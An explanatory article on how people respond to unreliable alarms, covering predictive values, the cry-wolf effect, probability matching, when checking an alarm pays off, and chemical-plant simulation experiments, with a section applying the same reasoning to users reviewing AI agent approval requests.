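# Checking an alarm before acting: how the chance to verify, and its cost, changes responses to unreliable alarms and AI agent approval requests

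## Unreliable alarms and the ways people can respond to them

An alarm system monitors a process and gives a signal when its readings suggest danger, such as smoke in an aircraft's hold or a chemical product outside its specification. Usually a person, the operator, decides how to respond. Operators have other work to do at the same time (called concurrent tasks in the research literature), and any given alarm may be false, so they must choose whether to drop that work and act on the alarm or carry on. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this decision since the 1980s. Many of their findings depend on whether the operator can check other information before deciding.

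The simplest alarm system has two states. It stays silent (or shows a green light) while a measurement is on the safe side of a threshold, and sounds when the measurement crosses it. Measurements are noisy, so wherever the designer puts the threshold, some safe cases will set off the alarm and some dangerous ones won't. The four possible outcomes are a hit (danger and an alarm), a miss (danger but no alarm), a false alarm (an alarm but no danger) and a correct rejection (no danger and no alarm). Designers often worry most about misses. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) note in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that designers therefore often make the system very sensitive, which causes many false alarms.

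### How often an alarm is right

Two rates describe the detector itself. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it sounds. (It is easy to misread the false alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, which is a different number and often a much bigger one.)

Lowering an alarm's threshold raises both its hit rate and its false alarm rate, so neither rate alone shows how good the detector is. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, uses a separate measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well a detector or a person tells dangerous cases from safe ones, apart from any general tendency to answer "dangerous". It is calculated by converting each rate to the matching point on a standard bell curve, then subtracting the false alarm value from the hit value.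 A detector that sounded at random would have a d′ of 0. For a detector with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4, the converted values are 0.84 and −0.25 standard deviations from the mean, so d′ is about 1.09. Raising this detector's threshold until it caught only half of the dangerous cases would lower the false alarm rate to about 0.14 and leave d′ unchanged.

When an alarm sounds, the operator can't be sure whether the situation is dangerous and wants to know how likely the alarm is to be right. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "all normal" signals that are correct.

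PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

Both depend on the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event occurs among all cases, before anyone takes an alarm into account. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, worked with a detector that had the rates above, 0.8 and 0.4, and varied only the base rate. In 1,000 cases, such a detector produces roughly the following:

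| Dangerous cases | Hits | False alarms | PPV | Misses | Correct rejections | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 380 | 0.10 | 10 | 570 | 0.98 |
| 333 (a third) | 266 | 267 | 0.50 | 67 | 400 | 0.86 |
| 820 (82%) | 656 | 72 | 0.90 | 164 | 108 | 0.40 |

So alarms from the same device, with the same d′, are right about one time in ten in one setting and nine times in ten in another. The device is twice as likely to sound in a dangerous case as in a safe one, so an alarm doubles the odds of danger, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, still far below even. Odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 1, and 4.5 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. Silence is a third as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one (0.2 against 0.6), so it cuts the odds of danger to a third of what they were.

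Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. With a hit rate of 0.99, a false alarm rate of 0.01 and one dangerous case in a thousand, about 91% of alarms are false. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) also note that the proportion of alarms that are true (the PPV) is often low, even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

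Smoke alarms in aircraft cargo compartments are a real example. Blake (2000), in *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999*, found 200 false alarms for every real one over the last five years of the period, a PPV of about half a percent (though the number of incidents missing from the databases was unknown). Selena Chin's thesis, *The Scalability of Smoke Detectors and the Viability of New Detection Methods*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in 2019, cites a lower figure: about 91% of reported incidents were nuisance alarms, from sources such as dust, insecticide and water particles in humid air.

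Operators rarely know a system's hit rate or false alarm rate. But Manzey and colleagues point out that operators can get a more or less accurate sense of its positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) by working with it.

### Obeying and ignoring

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alarm system. Compliance means taking the action the alarm calls for when it sounds. Reliance means doing nothing as long as no alarm sounds. Someone who works with the detector in the top row of the table has good reason to do nothing when it is silent, but little reason to act on its alarms. With the detector in the bottom row, nearly every alarm deserves action, but an operator who relaxes whenever the light is green will miss a lot of danger. In theory, then, compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance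 on the NPV. Researchers dispute whether people keep the two separate in practice, and some have found that false alarms also reduce reliance.

The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, is people's tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alarms after many false ones. The standard early work on it is Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), which includes a chapter on what Breznitz called "the false alarm effect". The idea is that each false alarm reduces the system's credibility, and people then take less protective action.

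In July 2020, sirens in Carnation, a small city in Washington State downstream of the Tolt Dam, falsely warned for 38 minutes that the dam had failed. Local officials could not verify whether it was failing while people tried to flee on clogged roads, according to the City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025). Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports eight false alarms over four years. The mayor told the Valley Record that he went up to the evacuation site during three of them and nobody else came (*A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*, 2025).

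It is hard to call the residents unreasonable. The Seattle review cites an estimate that the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given year. With about two false alarms a year, the odds against any particular siren being real are roughly 20,000 to 1, even if the sirens would never miss a real failure. A resident who stays at home will almost certainly be right, but could drown if the dam has failed.

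(The effect is not universal. Nautilus also quotes a 2015 literature review in which disaster researchers found that much of the work on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods shows no cry-wolf effect at all.)

An operator may have only the alarm and a sense of how often it has been right to go on. One policy is extreme responding, which means responding to nearly all alarms or to nearly none. Another is probability matching, which means responding to about the same share of alarms as are true, so someone who believes 70% of alarms are real acts on about 70% of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) brought the term "probability matching" to the study of alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

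Matching reduces accuracy. At a PPV of 0.7, an operator who obeys every alarm is right 70% of the time. One who obeys a random 70% of alarms is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, because the alarms they skip are no more likely to be false than the rest. If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the best policy without further information is to obey every alarm when the PPV is above 0.5 and none when it is below.

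In practice the two errors are seldom equally serious. Where a miss could kill people, it can make sense to obey every alarm even at a PPV far below 0.5, and organisations sometimes require operators to do so. Manzey and colleagues give the example of the collision-avoidance system in airliners, where pilots are normally required to follow every alert. Cargo smoke alarms are treated similarly. Under the typical flight manual, Blake writes, the crew must shut off ventilation to the compartment, discharge the fire suppressant if there is any, and land at the nearest suitable airport. An estimate from the late 1990s, which the FAA thought about right, put the cost of such a diversion at $30,000 for a narrow-body aircraft and $50,000 for a wide-body. That is a lot to pay when 200 of every 201 alarms are false, and landing at an unfamiliar airport with a short runway brings its own risks.

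### Checking before deciding

Some cargo compartments are open to the crew in flight, which allows a third response: checking for a fire before acting. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B747 False Fire Warning Concerns* (2026) relays a captain's account of a Boeing 747 freighter carrying flowers in November 2025. A fire warning came on for the rear of the main deck. The crew had discussed the possibility of a false warning before take-off, because cold, damp cargo can fill the air with fog and set off the smoke detectors. An extra crew member went to look and neither saw nor smelled smoke. The crew decided not to run the fire checklist, the captain turned up the heat to clear the fog, and the warning went out within about six minutes. After a second inspection, they landed normally.

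The captain was still alarmed, mainly because the same warning could have come from the lower hold, where nobody could have gone to look. In that case, the captain wrote, "we have to assume it is real", and the flight could have ended in a forced landing away from any airport or in the sea. This is one pilot's account, and NASA says it doesn't have enough detail to assess the account's accuracy. But the comparison is unusually clean because the aircraft, the cargo and the likely cause of the alarm are the same in the real and imagined cases. The right response changes completely because a person can go and look in only one of them.

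A check (or cross-check) means looking at information other than the alarm to see whether the alarm is true before deciding what to do. Alarm validity information is the raw data or other evidence that makes a check possible. On the 747, it was the state of the air on the main deck. An operator who has this information can obey the alarm, ignore it, or check first and then obey or ignore it.

Manzey and colleagues describe the choice as having two stages. An operator who thinks the alarm is almost certainly true or almost certainly false can obey or ignore it without checking. An operator who is less sure checks first and then decides how to respond. Operators can also check the gauges when no alarm has sounded but they doubt that all is well, which is a way of relying on the system less.

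Checking takes time from the concurrent task, and if the alarm is real, the fire keeps burning while somebody inspects the hold. The break-even point, where the expected benefit of checking equals these losses, depends on the PPV and on how much harm each kind of error does. Over-checking means checking when the expected benefit is smaller than the losses. A check can also be inconclusive. If a crew member finds no smoke, a fire is much less likely, but one may still be smouldering inside a closed container.

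Manzey and colleagues name remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts as typical alarms that people cannot check. A guard who sees a smoke alarm light up for an unstaffed building across town, with no camera there, can judge the alarm only by how often it has been wrong before. By contrast, an operator in a plant control room can check a high-temperature alarm against the temperature trace and a second sensor on the next screen. In a few seconds, the operator can see whether the reading climbed steadily or jumped to an impossible value, as it might if the sensor had broken.

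Adding a camera or a phone call can make it possible to check an alarm that people couldn't check before. People also improvise their own checks. One Carnation resident told Nautilus that if the siren went off again, she would wait and try to find out whether it was real, though she added that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

People who use AI agents now face a similar choice. These AI systems can run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money on a user's behalf. In an approval request, the agent asks the user to allow or refuse its next action. The request may show the action details, meaning the exact command, file, recipient or amount. The user can allow the action at once, refuse it, or study the details first. Experiments are needed to find out whether those details help users the way raw data help operators respond to alarms.

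## When a check is worth its cost

An operator can decide whether to check an alarm by comparing the average losses from ignoring it, obeying it and checking it. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, which equals the PPV if the operator knows nothing else about this particular alarm. Let M be the loss from a miss (how much worse it is to ignore a real danger than to act on it), F the loss from acting on a false alarm, and c the cost of a check, such as the time it takes from the concurrent task. Assume for now that a check is always right.

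Ignoring the alarm loses M if it is true, so on average it loses pM. Obeying loses F if the alarm is false, so on average it loses (1 − p)F. Checking loses c either way, after which the operator does the right thing. So checking pays when c is smaller than both pM and (1 − p)F, which means:

c/M < p < 1 − c/F

Below this range the operator should ignore the alarm, and above it they should obey.

Suppose a miss costs M = 100 and a needless response costs F = 10. If a check costs c = 1, the operator should check whenever p, the probability that the alarm is true, is between 0.01 and 0.9. If a check costs 4, the range narrows to 0.04 to 0.6. The two limits meet when c = MF/(M + F), which is about 9 here. If a check costs more than that, it is never worthwhile, and the operator should obey the alarm when p is above F/(M + F), or about 0.09, and ignore it otherwise.

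| Cost of a check | Range of p when M = 100 and F = 10 | Range of p when M = 10 and F = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.04 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.08 to 0.20 | never |

When the two errors cost the same, the range is centred on 0.5, where a check is also worth the most. Manzey and colleagues predicted this pattern for their own experiments, with the most checking at a PPV of 0.5 and the least at 0.1 and 0.9. As they point out, PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9 leave an operator equally uncertain, but a check is equally valuable at both only if the errors cost the same. With M = 100 and F = 10, a check saves a loss of 9 at p = 0.1 and a loss of 1 at p = 0.9, before subtracting its own cost. The saving is largest at p = 0.09, where ten out of eleven alarms are false.

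Raising the cost of a check shrinks the range from both ends, but not equally. In the first case in the table, each extra unit of cost raises the lower limit by 0.01 and lowers the upper limit by 0.1. So when misses are worse than false alarms, making checks harder should lead people to obey most of the alarms they no longer check and ignore the rest.

The rule also applies when no alarm has sounded, with p as the probability that there is danger anyway (1 − NPV). At an NPV of 0.98 and the same error costs, checking the gauges is worthwhile if it costs 1 but is over-checking if it costs 4.

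### Checks that can be wrong

Real checks make mistakes. Let h be the share of true alarms in which the check finds the danger, and f the share of false alarms in which it wrongly "finds" one. An operator who follows the result loses c + p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)fF on average. Comparing this with pM and (1 − p)F, as before, gives new limits:

lower limit = (c + fF) ÷ (hM + fF)

upper limit = ((1 − f)F − c) ÷ ((1 − f)F + (1 − h)M)

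If M = 100, F = 10 and c = 1 as before, but the check is wrong one time in ten in both directions, checking is the best choice when p is between about 0.02 and 0.42. For a perfect check, the range was 0.01 to 0.9. The upper limit falls so far because the check sometimes leads the operator to dismiss a correct alarm. At p = 0.6, obeying loses 4 on average and checking loses 7.4, of which 6 comes from real dangers that the check misses. Even if c were 0, an operator should obey without checking once p passed 0.47.

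Aircraft cargo smoke alarms show how accurate a check may need to be. With Blake's figures of 200 false alarms for every real one and $30,000 for a diversion, diverting for every alarm wastes nearly $30,000 per alarm on average. If failing to act on a real fire cost $100 million, an illustrative figure, ignoring every alarm would lose about $500,000 per alarm. Having a crew member inspect the hold, but miss one fire in ten, would cut that loss to about $50,000, which is still worse than diverting every time. The inspection would have to catch about 94% of fires to break even with diverting.

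A check is also less useful when it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the alarm. Fog that sets off one smoke detector will probably set off a second one of the same type. If the second detector goes off just as often when the first alarm is false as when it is true (h = f), it adds no information, and the range disappears even at zero cost.

If the delay from checking lets a real danger do extra damage D, the expected cost of checking becomes c + pD. With a perfect check, c = 1 and D = 10, checking is worthwhile when p is between 0.01 and 0.45. So delay, like an unreliable check, is mostly a reason not to check alarms that are usually right.

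Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to test for a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from a test's reliability and risks and a treatment's benefits and risks. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for tuberculosis that match the two limits above when c is zero. They add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even between the thresholds, typically when the probability of disease is just above the lower one.

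Their review includes a study by Boyles and colleagues that shows how the range moves. Clinicians chose whether to test, treat or do neither for hypothetical patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. The researchers used these choices to estimate each treatment threshold, then calculated the range of tuberculosis probabilities in which a standard test would be useful. The range was 8.2% to 97% for a stable hospital patient and 0.08% to 23% for an unstable patient, for whom a missed case is more dangerous.

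The review also found that calculated thresholds for treating without a further test were around 2–3%, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. Since the threshold is F/(M + F), the calculated figures imply that a missed case is 32 to 49 times as bad as needless treatment, while the physicians' figures imply one to four times. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that physicians may give extra weight to harm they cause themselves. If so, an observer who uses only the calculated costs may think someone is checking too much or too little when that person is acting sensibly by their own values.

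### The operator and the alarm as one system

The break-even rule identifies the best choice but doesn't describe how people reach it, and few operators do the calculation when an alarm sounds. Manzey and colleagues give a two-stage account in which operators first decide whether they need to check at all. They credit it to *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), a paper on air traffic controllers. Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that traditional signal detection theory doesn't fully explain what controllers do. Controllers sometimes act independently of an alert, and sometimes delay their response to it until they have more information.

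In the first stage, the operator judges whether p is below, inside or above the rule's range, and checks only if it is inside. An operator who wrongly places p below the range won't check, and so may never see the evidence that would correct the mistake.

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the alarm and the person as a single detection system in which both receive noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the person and the alarm together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

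The break-even rule suggests one reason. Suppose an alarm is so sensitive that its PPV is 0.03, and a miss costs 100. An operator with little else to do, for whom a check costs 1, should check every alarm, and the system will catch nearly everything its sensors pick up. But if the operator is busy and a check costs 4, they should ignore every alarm, which makes the system useless. A less sensitive alarm with a higher PPV would miss more by itself, but the busy operator would still check it.

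Meyer also analysed the best response to a warning, but treated it as only one influence on behaviour. He sorted the influences into normative, task and operator factors. The rule covers the normative factors (probabilities and the costs of errors) and reduces the task factors to a single number, c. It leaves out differences between operators and assumes that they know p, M and F, or at least act as if they did.

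### What people pay for a warning

In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested whether people value warnings as an expected-value maximiser would. Their 207 participants, mostly students, each started with $25. A participant who drew a black ball lost $20 unless they had already paid $5 for protection. Participants knew the probability of a black ball (10%, 20%, 30% or 50%) and could offer up to $5 for a hint about the ball's colour.

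The hints came from imaginary gremlins, some of whom were honest, while others always said "black" or always said "white". Participants knew how many of each kind were in the group but not which one would give the hint. They each made an offer for the hint, and its price was random. If the price was no higher than a participant's offer, they paid the price and got the hint, so it was best to offer exactly what the hint was worth to them.

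Buying a hint is like paying for a check, except that no alarm has sounded. Needless protection costs $5, so F = 5. Going unprotected when the ball is black costs $20 instead of the $5 for protection, so M = 15. A perfect hint is worth $1.50 when the probability of a black ball is 10%, $3 at 20%, $3.50 at 30% and $2.50 at 50%.

On average, offers were close to the theoretical values, but only 22% were within 50 cents of them. A quarter were at least $1 too high, and another quarter at least 83 cents too low. Across all hints, the average offer rose from $0.86 at a 10% probability of danger to $2.10 at 50%, while the theoretical value was highest at 30%. People seem to have offered more as the danger became more likely, even when the hint became less useful.

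Participants also reacted about equally to false alarms and misses at every probability of a black ball. When a black ball is unlikely, false alarms should matter more, because there are more safe draws in which they can happen. At a probability of 10%, a given rise in the false alarm rate should reduce a hint's value three times as much as the same rise in the miss rate. At 50%, the miss rate should matter three times as much as the false alarm rate. Ugarov and colleagues tested several explanations, including attitudes to risk, and concluded that many people didn't distinguish false alarms from misses. For example, when the only dishonest gremlins were ones that always said "black", a "white" hint had to be true, yet 28% of participants bought protection after one, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest.

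In 295 of 1,242 choices, participants offered money for a hint that could not change what they did next. This is the experiment's closest equivalent to over-checking. However, the participants were given the probabilities, while operators mostly learn how good an alarm is by using it. The experiment is decent evidence that the rule gets average valuations roughly right, but much weaker evidence that individuals will check in the right cases.

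### When an AI agent should ask for confirmation

The designer of an AI agent can also decide how often it asks the user for a check. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz analysed a single decision about whether to ask. According to Mutlu's course slides on interaction design, Horvitz used two threshold probabilities to determine when the software should act, ask the user or do nothing.

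*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to tasks with many steps. Agents often complete a whole task before the user sees the result, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task has only a 35% chance. Having the user confirm every step would keep early mistakes from spoiling later steps, but it would waste the user's time.

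The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model counts the time these stages take. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds the time to confirm the work so far to the expected time to find an error and redo steps, weighted by the probability that the first error falls at each step. Then it adds the expected time for the rest of the task. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoint schedule with the lowest total time.

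In one worked example, all the times are equal and the five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth. It skips the check after the fourth because the later steps are more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that did online shopping, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but checkpoints made tasks 4.5% slower when the error came late.

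These figures probably overstate the benefit of the checkpoints, because every task in the comparison contained an error. Under the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and extra checks on those tasks only take time. With more reliable agents, error-free tasks would be more common and the model would schedule fewer checks.

A bigger limitation is that the model measures only time. It assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is.

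The break-even rule shows why that could make sense. For an approval request, p is the probability that the proposed action is bad, M is the harm from allowing a bad action, and F is the loss from refusing a good one. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad and would destroy eight hours of work, while refusing a good action wastes a minute. Reading the details is then worth up to about 29 seconds per request if the user would always recognise the bad action, or about 14 seconds if they would notice it only half the time.

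## Experiments in which alarms could not be checked

When people can't check alarms, their best policy is to obey all of them or ignore all of them, depending on the share of alarms that are true (the PPV) and how harmful it is to obey a false alarm or ignore a true one. Someone who obeys only some alarms is guessing which ones are true. But Bliss and colleagues found that most people obey some alarms and ignore others.

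In one experiment, 138 undergraduates did a demanding hand-eye coordination task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, shown in green, yellow or red and accompanied by warning sounds from airliner cockpits. About 90% of the students matched their response rates to the percentage of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value, or PPV). The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a doctoral dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also affected response rates modestly.

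Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a background tracking task. Participants earned bonuses for tracking accurately and responding quickly. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, but slow at 0.25, the lowest PPV in the experiment. At middle-to-low PPVs, the response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow.

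Getty and colleagues considered these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties they had set. If so, a slow response to a real danger must have cost more than a needless interruption. Under the break-even rule, switching between 0.25 and 0.39 is right when the slow response costs about 1.6 to 3 times as much.

### A simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. In their first experiment, 56 students did two jobs at once. The researchers told them that both jobs were equally important.

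One job was ordering chemicals. The screen showed how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, and the participant had 15 seconds to work out the difference, type it in and send the order. The other job was quality control. About six containers of the finished product arrived each minute, and each stayed for five seconds. An automatic system showed a green light if it classified the container as fine and a red light if it classified the molecular weight as too high. The participant could let the container pass or send it for rework with a couple of clicks. They had no other information about whether the light was right.

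All participants used the detector described earlier. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81% across five groups of 10 to 12 people, so that the alarms had a PPV of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the group.

Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after every wrong decision. They then estimated how often the system had been right, and the researchers showed them the true figures so that they did not have to guess the PPV during the experiment itself. The experiment consisted of two blocks of 100 containers without the buzzer.

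A correct order earned 1.5 points. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, whether the error was a miss or needless rework. On the alarm task, it was therefore best to ignore alarms when the PPV was below 0.5 and obey them when it was above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every policy earned the same on average, although ignoring alarms left a little more time for orders. Participants received a basic €7 and could earn up to €8 more for their performance.

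### How averages can hide individual strategies

In the second block, participants responded to about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and to nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. Up to a PPV of 0.5, the average response rate rose almost exactly in step with the PPV. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) describes the averages at the lower PPVs as a kind of probability matching. Its data seem to come from the same experiment, since the participants' mean age and the numbers of men and women are identical.

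Manzey and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at individuals. They called a strategy extreme if a person responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, and mixed otherwise. Of the 56 participants, 35 used an extreme strategy. At PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, 16 of 21 people responded to nearly all alarms and five used a mixed strategy. At PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 of 35 people ignored nearly all alarms, 16 used a mixed strategy and three responded to nearly all alarms.

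| PPV | Ignored nearly all | Mixed (their average response rate) | Obeyed nearly all | Average response rate of the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 (0.20) | 1 | about 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 (0.47) | 1 | about 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 (0.66) | 1 | about 0.47 |

(The number of people in each cell follows from the degrees of freedom in the researchers' statistical tests. The group averages are calculated by treating "nearly all" as all.)

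The group averages in the last column nearly match the PPV, but individuals responded very differently. At a PPV of 0.3, about half the group ignored nearly every alarm, one person obeyed every alarm, and the rest responded to nearly half of them. A group in which three people in ten obeyed every alarm and the other seven ignored them all would also average 0.30, even though nobody in it matched their response rate to the PPV. The two clusters of response times in Getty's experiment could also reflect differences between people, although one person alternating between fast and slow responses would produce them too.

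Even the people who responded to some alarms and ignored others didn't closely match their response rate to the PPV. On average, they responded to a larger share of alarms than the PPV in all three groups, and also at a PPV of 0.7, where they responded to 84% of alarms. The difference at 0.3 wasn't statistically significant, but with only five people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

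Group averages at middling PPVs also vary a lot between experiments. Wiczorek and colleagues used the same simulation with a PPV of 0.43, and participants responded to 38 of 68 alarms, or about 55%. In an earlier study with the same PPV, participants responded to 70%, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Each group had about 15 people, so the average would have risen by about 13 percentage points if two people had responded to every alarm instead of none.

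Participants in the first plant experiment treated green lights separately from alarms. When the NPV (the share of green lights that were correct) was 0.86 or higher, they all let nearly every green-lit container pass, however many false alarms they had seen. This supports Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, although Manzey and colleagues say they didn't design the experiment specifically to test it. At the lowest NPV, 0.41, the best policy was to rework every container, but only two of the ten people in that group overrode more than 90% of green lights.

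### Why the two experiments disagree

Bliss and colleagues classed about 90% of people as matchers, while only 21 of the 56 people in the plant simulation mixed. Part of the gap arises because the simulation included PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, at which a perfect matcher responds to 10% or 90% of alarms and so counts as extreme rather than mixed. Without those two groups, about half of the participants in the simulation mixed.

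Definitions may matter too. If "all-or-none" in the earlier experiment meant every alarm or none, a student who responded to 95% of alarms would have counted as a matcher there but as an extreme responder in the plant experiment. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) used "matching" for any response rate between 10% and 90%, whatever the PPV.

The plant experiment also had several features that discourage matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly guess which of two options will win. People choose the likelier option more consistently when they get rewards, when they have more trials, and when they know the sequence is random. Manzey's participants were paid for performance, had 100 practice trials with feedback, and knew the exact PPV.

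The alarms in Bliss's experiment varied in urgency, which gave students a reason to treat some differently. A student who responded only to red alarms would have had a middling response rate without matching it to the alarms' reliability. But urgency had only a modest effect, so this probably explains little of the difference.

Bliss's later work is closer to the plant results. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 review in which Bliss examined a set of his own experiments with PPVs of 0.5 to 0.75 and found rates of extreme responding as high as 52% when people couldn't check. It seems safe to say that many people respond to some alarms and ignore others when they can't check, but not that 90% of operators do.

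### What mixing costs, and why people do it

Suppose the PPV is p and someone responds to a randomly chosen share r of alarms. The share of correct decisions is:

accuracy = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

For any given p, this is a straight line in r, so unless the line is flat, its highest point is at one end, where the person obeys every alarm or ignores every alarm. Matching lowers accuracy most at PPVs of 0.25 and 0.75, two of the three that Bliss and colleagues used. The drop there is 12.5 percentage points, so the earlier example, a fall from 70% to 58% correct at a PPV of 0.7, is close to the worst case.

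At a PPV of 0.5, mixing (responding to some alarms and ignoring others) does not reduce expected accuracy. Seven of the 16 people who mixed in the plant experiment's three low-PPV groups were at this PPV, so it would be unfair to call their decisions poor. The five who mixed at a PPV of 0.3 did lose by it. Responding to 47% of alarms at random is right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for ignoring them all. Over a block of 100 containers, that difference amounts to about 35 points, roughly what 24 correct orders would earn.

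Mixing doesn't become the best policy when misses are worse than false alarms, because the expected loss is still a straight line in r.

Manzey and colleagues think the people who responded to some alarms and ignored others were probably "hesitant to just ignore alarms" and compromised between taking them seriously and getting on with their other work. This would explain why they responded more often than would be expected from the PPV, although the experiment didn't test it directly. A person who responds to 47% of alarms at random will deal with about 47% of the dangers the alarm detects, rather than none if they ignore every alarm.

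Another explanation, from research on guessing games, is that matching is an intuitive first answer, which people correct only if they stop to think. Koehler and James, in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that people matched even with money at stake and no pattern to exploit. When the strategy of always choosing the likelier option was described to them, many of the matchers rated it as better. If operators are similar, explaining the better strategy might change what some of them do.

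The other explanation is that people look for patterns in random sequences. In Saldana and colleagues' own experiment, adults chose between shapes 240 times, and one shape won 70% of the time. They chose it about 70% of the time at first and more often later. The increase was larger with three shapes than with two, perhaps because patterns are harder to look for among three. Manzey and colleagues randomized the order of true and false alarms, so participants had no pattern to find. In a real plant, false alarms may cluster when a sensor is faulty or the morning is damp, so looking for patterns could be sensible.

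### Trust and perceived reliability

Many theories hold that people's experience with an alarm determines how much they trust it, and that trust determines how often they respond. To test this, Wiczorek and Manzey asked participants after the practice block to estimate how many correct and false signals they had seen, and used the estimates to calculate each person's perceived PPV. Participants also marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. Their perceived PPVs were fairly accurate, but too high when the true PPV was 0.1 and too low when it was 0.7 or 0.9.

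Perceived PPV correlated 0.65 with the response rate and 0.30 with trust, and trust correlated 0.35 with the response rate. If perceived PPV affected responses through trust, it should predict them much less well when trust is held constant, but Wiczorek and Manzey found no such drop. The three correlations imply that about 8% of the link between perceived PPV and responding runs through trust.

The trust ratings are perhaps stronger evidence. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at 0.1, yet people responded to far fewer alarms at 0.1. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were mainly rating how predictable the alarm was, and an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 is predictable because it is wrong nine times out of ten.

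However, the experiment measured trust with a single rating, and the researchers note that some other studies found a close relationship between trust and responses. The correlation of 0.65 also combines all five groups, so the real PPV could have influenced both people's estimates and their behaviour, especially if the researchers showed them the true figures in between. The experiment is good evidence that stated trust matters less than the PPV, but much weaker evidence that people who misjudge the PPV respond differently from others with the same alarm.

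### Designing alarms that people can't check

Making an alarm less sensitive can get people to respond to a larger share of its alarms. Zirk and colleagues used the plant simulation to compare a sensitive alarm with a PPV of 0.43 and a stricter one with a PPV of 0.69, both with a d′ of 1.7. Most people responded to only some of the sensitive alarm's warnings, but everyone obeyed the stricter alarm. The stricter alarm also led to the fewest misses overall, even though it detected fewer faults.

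In this set-up, 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. The sensitive alarm missed about one of them and the stricter alarm missed about seven. But a person who ignores four in ten of the sensitive alarm's warnings, without knowing which are true, will miss about 12 more faulty containers.

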